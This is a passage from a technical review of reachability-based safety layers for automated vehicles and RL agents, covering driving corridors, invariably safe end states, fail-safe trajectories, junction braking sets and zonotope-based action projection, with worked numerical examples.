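where a is the acceleration along the road and a_max is the total that the tyres can provide. With a_max at 11.5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s without braking can follow a curve with a radius of 35 metres. If it brakes at 10 m/s², the tightest curve has a radius of about 70 metres, and full braking leaves no grip for steering at all. Since a and v are already known when the layer plans the steering, this limit is also a simple bound on κ.

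Manzinger and colleagues tested trajectories from models of this kind on a BMW 7-series. The car drove a double lane change around a simulated pedestrian and a stationary obstacle, and its measured speed and curvature showed that it could follow the plan. The test supports the models for moderate manoeuvres on one course, but is weaker evidence for driving at the limit of grip.

### Covering the car with three circles

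Collisions are harder to check for a rectangular car because the space it takes up depends on its heading. The layer covers the car with three equal circles, centred on the rear axle, the front axle and the point midway between them. Since a circle takes up the same space whichever way the car points, the layer can enlarge each obstacle by the circles' radius and check only the three centres.

For a wheelbase of ℓ, the centres are approximately d, d + ½ℓe and d + ℓe from the reference path. These distances are linear in d and e, so requiring each centre to stay between a left and a right limit keeps the problem convex. With Wang and Althoff's wheelbase of 2.579 metres, the largest permitted heading difference moves the front centre about 36 centimetres further to the side than the rear one.

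The layer will reject some narrow gaps that the car could fit through, because the circles are wider than the car. A car with the dimensions in those parameters is 1.61 metres wide, and three circles that cover its corners need a radius of at least 1.26 metres, so they extend about 45 centimetres beyond the body on each side.

On a bend, the front axle runs outside the curve that the rear axle follows, so Manzinger and colleagues also enlarge each area they test by an amount based on the sharpest bend nearby. For this car, the front axle lies about 17 centimetres outside a curve with a radius of 20 metres and about 3 millimetres outside one with a radius of 1,000 metres.

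### Where the ego vehicle could go

To find the free space, the layer computes the ego vehicle's own reachable set. It uses a simpler model than the optimiser does: a point with a position and a speed in each direction, and an acceleration in each direction as input. Engineers call this a double integrator because acceleration adds up to speed and speed adds up to position. Along the road, one step is

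s → s + vΔt + ½aΔt², v → v + aΔt.

Unlike any real car, the model can move sideways without moving forwards, and it can brake and swerve at full strength at the same time. As with the abstractions for other vehicles, this extra freedom means the reachable set takes little computation.

The calculation starts from a small set of states around the measured state, with uncertainties of 0.1 metres and 0.1 m/s in each direction. At each step, the layer moves the set forward under all permitted accelerations. It then removes every position where the ego vehicle would overlap the predicted occupancies or the edge of the road, and continues from what is left. A position is reachable only if some sequence of collision-free positions leads to it, so the layer discards free road behind a barrier that the ego vehicle could not get past in time.

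In the highway scene, with accelerations of up to 11.5 m/s² and no initial uncertainty, the ego vehicle could stop after 17.4 metres or travel up to 63 metres in two seconds. The car ahead rules out positions beyond 54 metres in their shared lane. If the left lane is empty, the ego vehicle can still use positions up to 63 metres there.

The layer also has to record which speeds are possible at each position. A car that has covered 63 metres must be travelling at 43 m/s, whereas one that has covered 40 metres could be travelling at anywhere from about 10 to 30 m/s, depending on whether it accelerated or braked first. The layer stores these combinations as a polygon of position and speed along the road and a second polygon for motion across it. Söntges and Althoff introduced this representation in *Computing the Drivable Area of Autonomous Road Vehicles in Dynamic Road Scenes*. Each pair of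 polygons corresponds to a rectangle on the road, and the union of the rectangles is called the drivable area.

After each step, the rectangles increase in number and overlap. Manzinger and colleagues merge them, cut the result into rectangles that do not overlap, and then remove the areas covered by obstacles. The remaining shapes often have slanted or ragged edges, which they round inwards so that every remaining rectangle is free of collisions.

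The predicted occupancies must never be too small, but the ego vehicle's reachable set can safely include places that the real car cannot reach, because the optimiser uses a more detailed vehicle model and will not produce a trajectory to them.

### From free areas to driving corridors

The drivable area may consist of several separate pieces. *Efficient Driving Corridor Extraction for Autonomous Vehicles Using Best-First Reachability Analysis* (Lercher and Althoff, 2025) gives the example of a car overtaking while another approaches in the opposite lane. The overtaking car can drop back and let the oncoming car pass, or accelerate and finish overtaking, and each option corresponds to a separate piece. No compromise between the two is safe, so the optimiser needs to work on one piece at a time.

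To separate them, the layer stores each rectangle as a node in a graph. An edge joins two nodes if the vehicle can get from the first rectangle to the second in one time step. The layer begins with the areas at the two-second mark that overlap an invariably safe set and follows the edges backwards to the present. At each step, it groups touching rectangles into connected areas. A path through these areas from the present to the two-second mark is a driving corridor. In *Computing Possible Driving Corridors for Automated Vehicles*, Söntges and Althoff describe such a corridor as the union of all motions that carry out one sequence of decisions, such as overtaking one vehicle on the left and the next on the right.

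With only three options for each of five obstacles, listing every sequence of decisions in advance would produce 3⁵ = 243 sequences, many of them physically impossible. Reachability analysis considers only areas that the abstract vehicle can reach, so the work tends to decrease when the vehicle has less room to maneuver. In a test by Manzinger and colleagues on a recorded US highway scene with 29 moving obstacles, raising the ego vehicle's initial speed from 16.8 to 28.0 m/s shrank the drivable area by 75% and cut the number of stored sets from 2,025 to 535.

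The method can also find narrow gaps that a sampling-based planner misses. In a simulated version of the pedestrian test, without the stationary obstacle, a sampling planner tried 3,969 trajectories, and two got past the pedestrian safely. When Manzinger and colleagues required an extra 20 centimetres of clearance, none did, and they had to increase the number of trajectories to 26,901 before one succeeded. The corridor method solved both cases with the same settings. They acknowledge that a cleverer sampling strategy might do better, though it would need tuning for different situations.

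*CommonRoad-Reach*, by Irani Liu, Würsching and colleagues, describes the open-source toolbox that Wang and Althoff use for these calculations. Lercher and Althoff have since developed a method that searches the most promising part of the graph first and delivers one corridor before it has computed the whole reachable set. In 100 scenes from recorded German motorway traffic, their sampling planner always found a trajectory in the first corridor supplied by the older, exhaustive method. Wang and Althoff use an optimiser instead, but the result suggests that a safety layer will seldom need a second corridor on an ordinary motorway.

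### Speed first, then steering

The layer now has a list of corridors and solves the problem in this order:

1. It ranks the corridors by the sideways position in which the proposed trajectory ends. A corridor scores zero if its final safe set covers that position, and otherwise its score is the distance to the nearer edge of the set. The lowest score comes first.

2. In the first corridor, it reads off the smallest and largest value of s at each time step. These become the limits for motion along the road, and the optimiser finds the closest longitudinal inputs that respect them.

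3. It takes the planned value of s at each step and finds which sideways positions are free there. Connected over time, these form the lateral corridors.

4. It solves the second problem, for the closest lateral inputs within a lateral corridor.

If either problem has no solution, the layer tries the next corridor. The original algorithm by Manzinger and colleagues stops at the first trajectory that solves both problems, although they note that a planner with spare time could compute several and choose among them.

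The highway scene with an empty left lane shows why the layer needs two kinds of corridor. After two seconds, the free area is L-shaped because both lanes are free up to 54 metres, but only the left lane is free from there to 63. An L is not convex, so a straight line from the far end of the left lane to a point close behind the other car can pass through the area that car might occupy. But the values of s in the L form one unbroken interval, from 17.4 to 63 metres, which is convex. Because the area is connected, every s in the interval has at least one free sideways position.

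Once the layer has chosen s, it cuts across the L at that point. At 50 metres the cut includes both lanes, and at 60 metres only the left one. In both cases the free positions form a single interval. When an obstacle has free road on both sides, the cut has two parts, and the layer treats them as separate lateral corridors. Each corridor fixes the side on which the car passes, so the optimiser does not have to average left and right.

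Some sideways position is guaranteed to be free at each step, but the car may not be able to get from one position to the next. For example, the free space might be in the right lane at one step and in the left lane shortly afterwards, too soon for the car to change lanes. The lateral problem then has no solution, even though the longitudinal problem had one.

### In what sense is the result the closest?

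The corrected trajectory combines the closest longitudinal inputs in the chosen corridor with the closest lateral inputs for that longitudinal motion. Wang and Althoff describe it as the closest safe trajectory, but it may not be the closest of all safe trajectories, because the distance is minimized separately in each of the two problems.

"Closest" here refers to inputs rather than positions. Suppose the policy in the single-lane scene proposes 8 m/s² for the whole two seconds, and the layer may change the acceleration at every moment. The layer must shorten the distance covered from 56 metres to 54. The correction with the smallest sum of squares starts at 6.5 m/s² and rises steadily to 8, because an early reduction has longer to affect the position. Its squared difference from the proposed acceleration, summed over the two seconds, is 1.5. A constant 7 m/s² would also shorten the distance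 to 54 metres, but its sum is 2.

The actual input is jounce, which makes this effect much stronger. A change in jounce affects the final position in proportion to the cube of the time remaining, so a change made after one second has an eighth of the effect of the same change at the start. If only the final position matters, the smallest correction is therefore an early one. The vehicle drives only the first 0.4 seconds of each plan before the next cycle, and a correction for a danger two seconds away will change its motion almost at once.

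Pek and Althoff's planner interferes as little as possible in another sense. It keeps the intended trajectory until the last moment at which the vehicle can still escape, and attaches a fail-safe trajectory at that point. If the danger has passed by the next planning cycle, the vehicle may never deviate from its original plan. When it does have to deviate, the manoeuvre can be abrupt.

Fixing the speed before the steering can also produce a larger change than necessary. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 8 m/s² while moving into the empty left lane, and the ego vehicle would clear its old lane after 2 seconds. The left lane is free at every longitudinal position s that the proposal reaches, so the longitudinal problem leaves the acceleration unchanged. But after 1.94 seconds, the ego vehicle would reach the area that the car ahead might occupy, 0.06 seconds before clearing the old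 lane. The lateral problem must then make the ego vehicle steer faster. If it cannot, the layer rejects this combination and may keep the ego vehicle behind the other car. Optimising both directions together could have reduced the acceleration to 7 m/s² and kept the proposed steering.

The same difficulty arises with grip. A longitudinal plan that brakes hard may leave too little grip for the steering that the second problem requires. Pek and Althoff therefore reserve grip when their planner needs to swerve. For instance, moving 3.5 metres sideways in 1.2 seconds, with a steering delay of 0.2 seconds, takes a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s². Out of a total of 11.5 m/s², that leaves √(11.5² − 7²), or about 9.1 m/s², for braking or accelerating. They acknowledge that separate planning can still fail to produce a feasible trajectory when the two motions depend heavily on each other, and they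 rely on simple evasive manoeuvres and a stored fallback for such cases.

Wang and Althoff's tests indicate roughly how often the split keeps the layer from finding a solution on motorways. They ran the layer with random actions in 2,816 recorded scenes. At the start, the longitudinal problem had no solution in 16.48% of the scenes. In another 1.13%, the layer found a longitudinal solution but no lateral one, and Wang and Althoff point out that a different longitudinal trajectory might have made the lateral problem solvable. The split therefore accounted for at most a small share of the failures at the start. The figures do not show how often the layer found a solution that was further from the proposal than necessary.

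The ranking of corridors can also make the layer miss a safe trajectory closer to the proposal, because it compares only sideways positions at the end of the plan. Suppose a car in the left lane has usable space in front of it and behind it. Corridors into the two spaces can receive the same score. If the policy aims for the space in front and the layer tries the one behind first, the layer would return a trajectory that drops back, even though another is much closer to the proposal. In principle, this could happen even when the proposal is already safe. Solving the problem in every corridor and comparing the results would avoid this but require more computation.

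Such a comparison needs a common scale for longitudinal and lateral inputs. Longitudinal inputs can reach 1,000 m/s⁴, while lateral inputs, measured in units of curvature per second squared, cannot exceed 0.4. If their squares were added without weights, the longitudinal part would dominate, so engineers would have to decide how to weight steering against braking. Wang and Althoff avoid this choice by solving the two problems separately.

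Other methods get nearer to a joint optimum. Mixed-integer programming uses variables that are either 0 or 1 to represent choices such as "pass on the left", and can find the best solution across all of them. Schäfer, Manzinger and Althoff (2023) write in *Computation of Solution Spaces for Optimization-Based Trajectory Planning* that it guarantees a global optimum for the problem as stated but requires a lot of computing. They propose corridors for planning both directions together. At each moment, such a corridor has no gaps from side to side and passes every obstacle on one definite side, which removes the false minima that obstacles create. The optimiser can then use a more realistic vehicle model, in which speed and steering interact. However, the remaining problem is generally no longer convex, so a solver may need a good initial guess or a series of convex approximations. The problem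 also lacks the guarantee of a single lowest point that Wang and Althoff obtain by splitting the motion.

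## How can a two-second plan stay safe after it ends?

In the single-lane highway scene, accelerating at 7 m/s² avoids contact for two seconds but leaves the ego vehicle travelling at 34 m/s, right behind a car that may be travelling at 4 m/s. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the car ahead stops within 4²/(2 × 8) = 1 metre, while the ego vehicle needs 34²/(2 × 8), or about 72 metres. In that case, the ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision after the plan ends, even though the plan itself is collision-free.

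Wang and Althoff keep the short horizon and restrict the state in which a plan may end. A longer plan would only postpone the problem, and it would leave less room because the predicted occupancies grow with time. The acceleration disc around a car has a radius of 16 metres after two seconds and 64 metres after four. Pek, Koschi and Althoff warn in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that such sets can eventually block the whole drivable area.

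### States with a safe way on

The permitted end states belong to an invariably safe set. Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, define such states by recursion: a state is safe if the vehicle can get from it to another safe state without a collision. Written out, the set at time t is

S(t) = {x ∈ F(t) : χ(τ, x, Φ) ∈ F(τ) for all τ > t}.

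F(t) is the set of states in which the vehicle is clear of the areas that other road users could occupy at time t. Φ is a rule for driving from then on, such as "brake to a standstill", and χ(τ, x, Φ) is the state the vehicle reaches at time τ if it starts in x and follows Φ.

Pek and Althoff start the recursion with the ego vehicle standing still behind a stopped car. The ego vehicle avoids that car by not moving, and a driver who hits the ego vehicle from behind is at fault. Every state from which the ego vehicle can reach this standstill without a collision is therefore also safe, and so is every state from which it can reach one of those in the same way. Working backwards would eventually produce the full set of safe states, but it takes too long to do while driving.

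Pek and Althoff therefore compute only the states from which one known manoeuvre is certain to work. The result is an under-approximation, so it may leave out safe end states but never includes an unsafe one. They tested it on a simulated street with two collision-free 3.5-second plans for overtaking a car and ending up behind the next one. The plan that ended at 10.3 m/s passed the check. The other ended at 11.1 m/s and 2.7 metres further on, and it failed because the vehicle could no longer stop behind the car in front. The check took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The computed set also left out little of the true safe set in this scene, falling at most 3.1 metres short of an outer bound on it.

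### How slow must the plan end?

The known manoeuvre in Wang and Althoff's layer is full braking. At the end of the plan, the ego vehicle must be at least this far behind the car ahead:

d_safe = v²/(2a) − v_f²/(2a_f) + δv.

The ego vehicle has speed v, braking limit a and reaction time δ, and the car ahead has speed v_f and braking limit a_f. The same formula gave the gap that a merging driver must leave in front of the ego vehicle. To cover the worst case, the layer uses the rearmost position and the lowest speed that the prediction allows for the car ahead.

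Take the highway scene with Pek and Althoff's values of 8 m/s² for both cars and 0.3 seconds for the reaction time. With a constant acceleration u, the final speed is v = 20 + 2u, and the front bumper has covered 40 + 2u = 20 + v metres. The car ahead may be at 54 metres and doing 4 m/s, so the plan must satisfy

20 + v + (v²/16 − 4²/16 + 0.3v) ≤ 54.

Multiplying by 16 and collecting terms gives

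v² + 20.8v − 560 ≤ 0,

v ≤ (−20.8 + √(20.8² + 4 × 560))/2 ≈ 15.4 m/s.

The acceleration can therefore be at most (15.4 − 20)/2, or about −2.3 m/s². Proposals to accelerate at 2 m/s² or to hold 20 m/s both become plans to brake at 2.3 m/s².

This result is stricter than it needs to be because it assumes constant acceleration. If we let the inputs vary and ignore the limit on jerk, the ego vehicle could accelerate at 2 m/s² for almost a second, then brake fully and still end in a safe state. It would drive only the first 0.4 seconds of that plan before the next cycle. If the car ahead had not braked by then, the new prediction would start further up the road, and the ego vehicle could postpone braking again.

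Wang and Althoff's optimiser instead minimises the change to the inputs, measured in squared changes of acceleration. In this scene, the smallest correction starts at about −3.4 m/s² and eases to −0.9, so the vehicle slows down at once. It keeps slowing in later cycles until the proposal itself meets the end condition. A proposal to hold 20 m/s behind a car at the same speed meets that condition once the gap reaches 46 metres, the distance covered in the plan's two seconds plus 0.3 seconds of reaction time.

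The formula compares only the points where the two cars come to rest. In their later paper on fail-safe planning, Pek and Althoff note that this comparison is enough if the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle. Otherwise the cars may touch while both are still moving. For example, an ego vehicle at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² stops in 45 metres, and a lorry at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 50. Without reaction time, the formula would require no gap. But the ego vehicle closes in by 8.3 metres before the two speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least that length. A second formula covers such cases. Wang and Althoff do not need it, because they assume the same limit of 11.5 m/s² for every vehicle.

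### Cars behind and alongside

If a plan ends in another lane, the driver behind must also have room to stop. The layer then requires a rear gap of v_r²/(2a_r) − v²/(2a) + δv_r, where v_r is the highest speed the car behind could have reached and a_r is its braking limit. With v_r at 25 m/s and the same values as before, an ego vehicle that ends the plan at 20 m/s needs 21.6 metres behind it. At 15 m/s it needs 32.5 metres, because it can stop in a shorter distance.

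Wang and Althoff assume that the driver behind reacts in 0.3 seconds, as the ego vehicle does, but that is quick for a human. A reaction time of one second would increase the distance from 21.6 metres to about 39. In the ego vehicle's current lane, the layer ignores the car behind, because that car's driver has to keep a safe distance.

A plan may also end with the car straddling two lanes, and the car must then keep the safe distances in both. The layer therefore allows only the combinations of position and speed that are permitted in both lanes. If the left lane is empty in the highway scene, a car that ends the plan across the lane marking must still be going slowly enough to stop behind the car in the right lane. That limit doesn't apply if it ends wholly in the left lane. In either case, the car must end pointing along the lane with its steering straight, because the formula assumes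 that it can brake at full strength along its path.

### Making the end condition convex

The optimiser can only handle a set of end states that is convex and has straight edges. The limit towards the car ahead is easy to approximate this way. Plotted as position against speed, it is a curve that bulges outwards from the permitted states, so straight segments between points on the curve lie within those states. Pek and Althoff's planner uses such segments. With braking at 8 m/s² and segments that each span 5 m/s, they add at most 39 centimetres to the required distance.

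The limit on the distance to the car behind curves the other way, so the safe states do not form a convex set. With that car at 25 m/s, an ego vehicle that ends at 10 m/s needs a gap of 40.3 metres, and one that ends at 20 m/s needs 21.6 metres. A convex set containing both states would also contain their midpoint, 15 m/s with a gap of 30.9 metres, which is unsafe because the vehicle needs 32.5 metres at that speed.

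Wang and Althoff solve this by drawing a straight line between the ends of the curved part and shifting it until the curve no longer crosses it. Here a shift of 1.6 metres is enough. On the motorway recordings, the straightened sets kept 91.6% of the original area on average, and each took 2.17 milliseconds to compute. A general method, which grows a convex region inside any shape, kept 90.7% and took 185.59 milliseconds. The difference in area is small compared with the variation between scenes, so the simple method's main advantage is speed. It works only for safe-distance sets, so a layer that also allowed for swerving would need the general method or a similar one.

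### Why the layer does not count on swerving

At higher speeds, a car often needs less road to steer around an obstacle than to stop in front of it. Moving 3.5 metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s² and a steering delay of 0.1 seconds takes about 1.04 seconds. At 20 m/s the car covers 21 metres in that time, but it would need 31 metres to stop, including its reaction time. Pek and Althoff therefore also count a state as safe if the car is certain to be able to swerve into the next lane and keep a safe distance there.

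In one example, a car travelling at 13.5 m/s cuts in 15 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. Braking would require a gap of 19.6 metres, so the state is safe only because the ego vehicle can still swerve, and it has 0.15 seconds left to begin.

Wang and Althoff leave out swerving to save computing time. To include it, the layer would also have to predict the motion of all other vehicles during the swerve, because the target lane must still have room when the ego vehicle arrives. Leaving it out cannot make the end condition unsafe, since every state the condition still accepts is safe by braking alone.

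They also found little benefit in their motorway scenes, where the states in which swerving would keep the car safe covered a smaller area on average than those in which braking would. This comparison is limited because it does not show how many states were safe only by swerving, which are the ones that matter in a sudden cut-in.

### Keeping a fail-safe trajectory ready

An end condition ensures that a safe continuation exists, but the vehicle also needs a plan it can follow if the next planning attempt fails. As in Althoff and Dolan's scheme, the vehicle in Pek and colleagues' framework always has a verified plan. This plan consists of the first part of an intended trajectory, which may be based on what other road users will probably do, and a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids every area they could lawfully occupy and ends in a safe state.

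The framework usually finds a new plan before the vehicle reaches the fail-safe part of the current one. The last verified plan stays in redundant memory, so it is still available if the planning computer breaks down. In two simulated scenes, prediction, planning and verification together took 16 and 14 milliseconds.

The later version by Pek and Althoff intervenes as late as possible, when the intended motion is about to leave the invariably safe set. They call the time until then the time-to-react. In the highway scene, with a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s², it is about 0.9 seconds.

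Pek and Althoff tested this version in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. For one experiment, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random target speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to a foam dummy car in its lane. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds and stopped the BMW just in front of the dummy. The vehicle remained safe in all 127 experiments, though the other moving road users were simulated or dummies and the traffic was simple.

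*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to critical scenes recorded in city traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner had no information about other road users.

### Does safety carry over from one cycle to the next?

Pek and Althoff argue by induction over the planning cycles that the vehicle always has a verified plan to follow. At the start, the vehicle stands still in a safe place, and it drives off only if its first plan passes the check. In every later cycle, it either switches to a new verified plan or keeps following the old one, including its fail-safe ending.

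A parked car easily meets the starting condition. Wang and Althoff used scenes that begin at motorway speed in traffic, so they removed those in which the layer found no longitudinal plan at the start and trained on scenes drawn from the remaining 2,352. The same problem would arise if a human driver handed over control while following another car too closely. The system would have to refuse control until it had found a first verified plan.

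Switching to a new plan is safe only if the vehicle follows it, and real cars drift from their planned path because of wind, sensor noise and imperfect control. Pek and colleagues therefore compute every position the car could occupy while its controller tries to follow the plan, and check that whole area against the prediction. Enlarging the obstacles by a fixed margin is a simpler alternative. Wang and Althoff's optimiser checks a single exact trajectory, which is enough in their simulation, but a real car would need one of these additions.

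When no new plan passes the safety check, the old one remains safe because the earlier prediction covered everything other road users could lawfully do. New measurements can only rule out some of those possibilities. This reasoning fails if someone breaks an assumption in the meantime. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* (Pek, Koschi and colleagues, 2017) divides a planned trajectory into stretches where the vehicle is guaranteed a safe way out and stretches where it is not, such as the middle of an overtaking manoeuvre. The planner tries to keep the stretches without that guarantee as short as possible.

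Wang and Althoff's version is most vulnerable at the end of the old plan. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectories last five seconds in their driving tests, long enough for the car to stop and stay stopped. A two-second plan usually ends with the vehicle still moving, since even braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. If no new plan passes in those two seconds, an emergency planner has to do the braking that the end state's safety depends on.

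The safe-distance formula assumes that the vehicle holds its speed for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at full strength. This is impossible under the optimiser's jerk limit of 10 m/s³, because braking would take 1.15 seconds to build up to 11.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, that build-up adds about as much stopping distance as a half-second delay. The end condition also restricts only position and speed along the road, so a plan may end while the vehicle is still accelerating. The induction therefore holds only if the emergency planner can brake much more abruptly than the optimiser does, or if the formula uses a longer reaction time.

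### Braking sets at intersections

At a junction, a vehicle that brakes at the wrong moment may stop in the path of crossing traffic, even if it stops behind the car ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) combines the safe-distance condition with conflict zones, which are parts of the ego vehicle's lane that another vehicle could also drive through. The safety layer computes the earliest time the other vehicle could reach a zone and treats the zone as blocked from then on.

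The agent chooses among 63 regular actions, which combine three lane choices, three directions at the junction and seven accelerations. For each action that the road permits, a conventional planner produces a trajectory, and the layer attaches two endings to it. The vehicle either brakes fully to a standstill, or accelerates fully until it has left the junction and then brakes to a standstill. The layer allows the action if, with at least one of these endings, the trajectory keeps its safe distances and stays out of every blocked zone. It masks the other actions, and if no regular action is left, the vehicle follows the ending it stored with its previous choice.

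Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres from a conflict zone that is 10 metres long. It can stop within 6.25 metres, so it may continue for now. If it accelerated at 8 m/s², it would clear the zone in about 1.9 seconds, and ending the plan this way would also be safe if no other vehicle could arrive sooner. But the car would leave the zone at more than 25 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues set the limit at 8 m/s² for both acceleration and braking, and few cars can accelerate that hard. On a real vehicle, the acceleration limit would have to match what the engine can deliver.

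They used about 4,800 scenes recorded at three junctions in Aachen, 70% for training the agents and the rest for testing. The scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists, and the agents received the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle. The table shows how often agents with different checks reached their goal in the test scenes, with the rate of collisions they caused in brackets.

| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
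|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

Only the two checks together prevented every collision for which the ego vehicle was responsible, but with both, the agent reached its goal in fewer than a third of the scenes. The lane check alone helped the agent reach its goal more often at two of the junctions, which suggests that removing bad options can make learning easier.

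Krasowski and colleagues attribute this mainly to cautious settings and missing traffic rules. The layer does not account for priority, so it blocks a zone even when the other vehicle would have to give way. They left out a fourth, more complex junction because the agent had no information about signs and lights, so it mostly stopped there and never reached its goal.

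## What other reachability methods constrain continuous actions?

Wang and Althoff's layer first finds the free road and then looks for inputs that keep the vehicle on it. Other methods start from the actions. They compute where each possible action would take the vehicle and rule out those that could lead into an obstacle. They differ mainly in when this computation is done and how much engineers must know about the vehicle.

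### Choosing from a family of plans

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen et al., 2021) defines a family of plans with a fixed shape and lets the agent choose only a few parameters. For the simulated car, the two parameters are the speed to reach after two seconds and the sideways position to reach after four. Every plan lasts six seconds and ends at a standstill, so a verified plan includes its own fail-safe ending. A conventional controller steers the car along the plan.

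Before the car drives at all, a program computes the positions along every plan in the family. A second calculation bounds how far the real car can stray from the plan it is following. The program stores both results as zonotopes, which are sets of the form

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₚgₚ, with every factor αᵢ between −1 and 1.

The point c is the centre, and the vectors gᵢ are called generators. In a plane, two generators give a parallelogram, and each additional generator in a new direction adds a pair of parallel sides. Reachability calculations with zonotopes require little computation. To apply a linear motion model, a program only has to transform the centre and the generators. To add an uncertainty centred on zero, it appends that uncertainty's generators to the list.

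For example, a car's plans might have a single parameter, a speed k between 0 and 10 m/s that it holds for two seconds, and its final position might be off by up to half a metre. The reachable set of positions and speeds is then a zonotope with centre (10, 5) and generators (10, 5) and (0.5, 0). It covers positions from −0.5 to 20.5 metres, which is far too wide to be useful. But the first generator's coefficient, α₁, determines the speed, because k = 5 + 5α₁. If the agent proposes 8 m/s, fixing α₁ at 0.6 leaves only the positions from 15.5 to 16.5 metres. Shao and colleagues call this slicing. If an obstacle begins 15 metres ahead, 8 m/s fails the safety check, but any speed below 7.25 m/s would pass.

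During the drive, RTS slices the stored set for the proposed plan and checks the result against the obstacles. If the plan fails, RTS samples other parameter values and uses the passing sample closest to the proposal. In the example, if it samples only whole numbers, it chooses 7 m/s. If no sample passes, the car continues its previous plan, which ends with the car stopped.

The bound on the tracking error is the weakest part of the argument. Reachability tools would give a bound too large to be useful, so Shao and colleagues rely on simulation. They divide the starting states and plan parameters into boxes, simulate the car at the corners of each box and enclose the errors they observe. For a simple actuator under linear feedback, they prove that the error is proportional to the parameter, so the largest error occurs at one end of the parameter's range. They assume that something similar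 holds for a whole car or drone. Their safety proof assumes the error bound holds, so it would not cover an error that peaks inside a box. The number of corners also doubles with each extra dimension.

In the driving experiment, a car with a top speed of 5 m/s had to cover 500 metres of road with stationary obstacles. With RTS, the agent reached the goal without a collision in all 500 test runs, and RTS intervened in 3.3% of cases. An agent without a safety layer collided in 17.6% of the runs. A version of RTS with a short list of permitted plans was just as safe, but the car got stuck in 12% of the runs because it lacked fine control over its speed. Planning took 0.058 seconds on average.

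RTS intervened much more often, in 90.6% of cases, in a simulated experiment in which a drone had to fly through a 100-metre tunnel full of obstacles. The drone reached the end in 83.4% of the runs and stopped safely in the others. Without RTS, the agent crashed every time. The reward was negative for most of the flight, so the agent had learned to end the flight early by crashing. RTS removes that option, which makes it easier to design a reward.

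These experiments included no other moving objects. Shao and colleagues note that predictions of other road users could extend the method to traffic, but a plan that ends at a standstill would then also have to end where stopping is safe.

### One reachable set for every action

RTS computes reachable sets for a simplified planning model and uses the error bound to account for the real vehicle's deviation from that model. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) uses the vehicle's nonlinear equations of motion directly. It also replaces sampling with optimisation, because sampling often fails to find a safe action when each action consists of many numbers.

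Kochdumper and colleagues compute a single reachable set for all permitted actions and track which action leads to which part of it. An ordinary zonotope is too crude for this, because in a nonlinear system the inputs can multiply one another or the state. They use a polynomial zonotope, which can include these effects because it multiplies generators by products and powers of the factors, such as α₁α₂ or α₁². The resulting set can have curved edges and need not be convex. The factors α represent the action, which the agent can choose, and the factors β represent what it cannot choose, such as disturbances and calculation errors.

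Their running example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and two inputs:

rate of change of x₁ = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w, rate of change of x₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂.

The disturbance w lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The inputs are u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂, so the two factors cover every permitted action. Starting from (0, 0) and holding the inputs constant for one second, the system reaches

x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β,

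x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂.

The unsafe region is where 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8. With both factors at 0, the system reaches about (3.4, 1.2). The two sums there are 14.8 and 8.2, so this action is unsafe.

A safe action has to bring at least one of the sums below its limit for every possible β. If α₁ stays at 0, the first sum is 14.8 + 0.5α₂ + 0.4β. Keeping it below 14 when β is 1 would require an α₂ less than −2.4, which is outside the permitted range. The second sum is 8.2 − 1.75α₂ + 0.1β, and it stays below 8 if α₂ exceeds 0.3/1.75, or about 0.17. Raising u₂ from 1 to just over 1.17 therefore makes the action safe. Without the uncertain term, α₂ would only have to exceed 0.11.

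If both factors can vary, the condition on the second sum becomes

2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3.

Suppose the agent proposes the action (0.3, 0), which is unsafe. The closest action that meets this condition is about (0.01, 0.19). Kochdumper and colleagues give (0.04, 0.2), which narrowly violates the condition as printed, probably because of rounding.

An action is safe if it meets the condition for at least one edge of the unsafe region, so the safe actions may form several separate areas. The shield uses mixed-integer optimisation to choose the edge. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, this always finds the smallest correction, whereas Wang and Althoff's layer selects one corridor before it optimises. The disadvantage is computing time. Ten overlaps between reachable sets and four-sided obstacles give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of edges, although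 a solver can usually discard most of them without checking each one.

To save time, the shield can enclose the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one, which makes all the conditions linear. Each product of factors then counts as a separate unknown, and the shield must allow for its worst value. In the example, the condition becomes

2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ ≤ −2.31.

This condition still guarantees safety, but it now excludes many safe actions. With α₁ at 0, no permitted value of α₂ is large enough to meet it. The closest action to the proposal that meets it is now about (−0.53, 0.62), three times as far away as before. The condition excludes so many safe actions because the example covers the whole range of inputs with one set. It excludes fewer when the vehicle's response is closer to linear.

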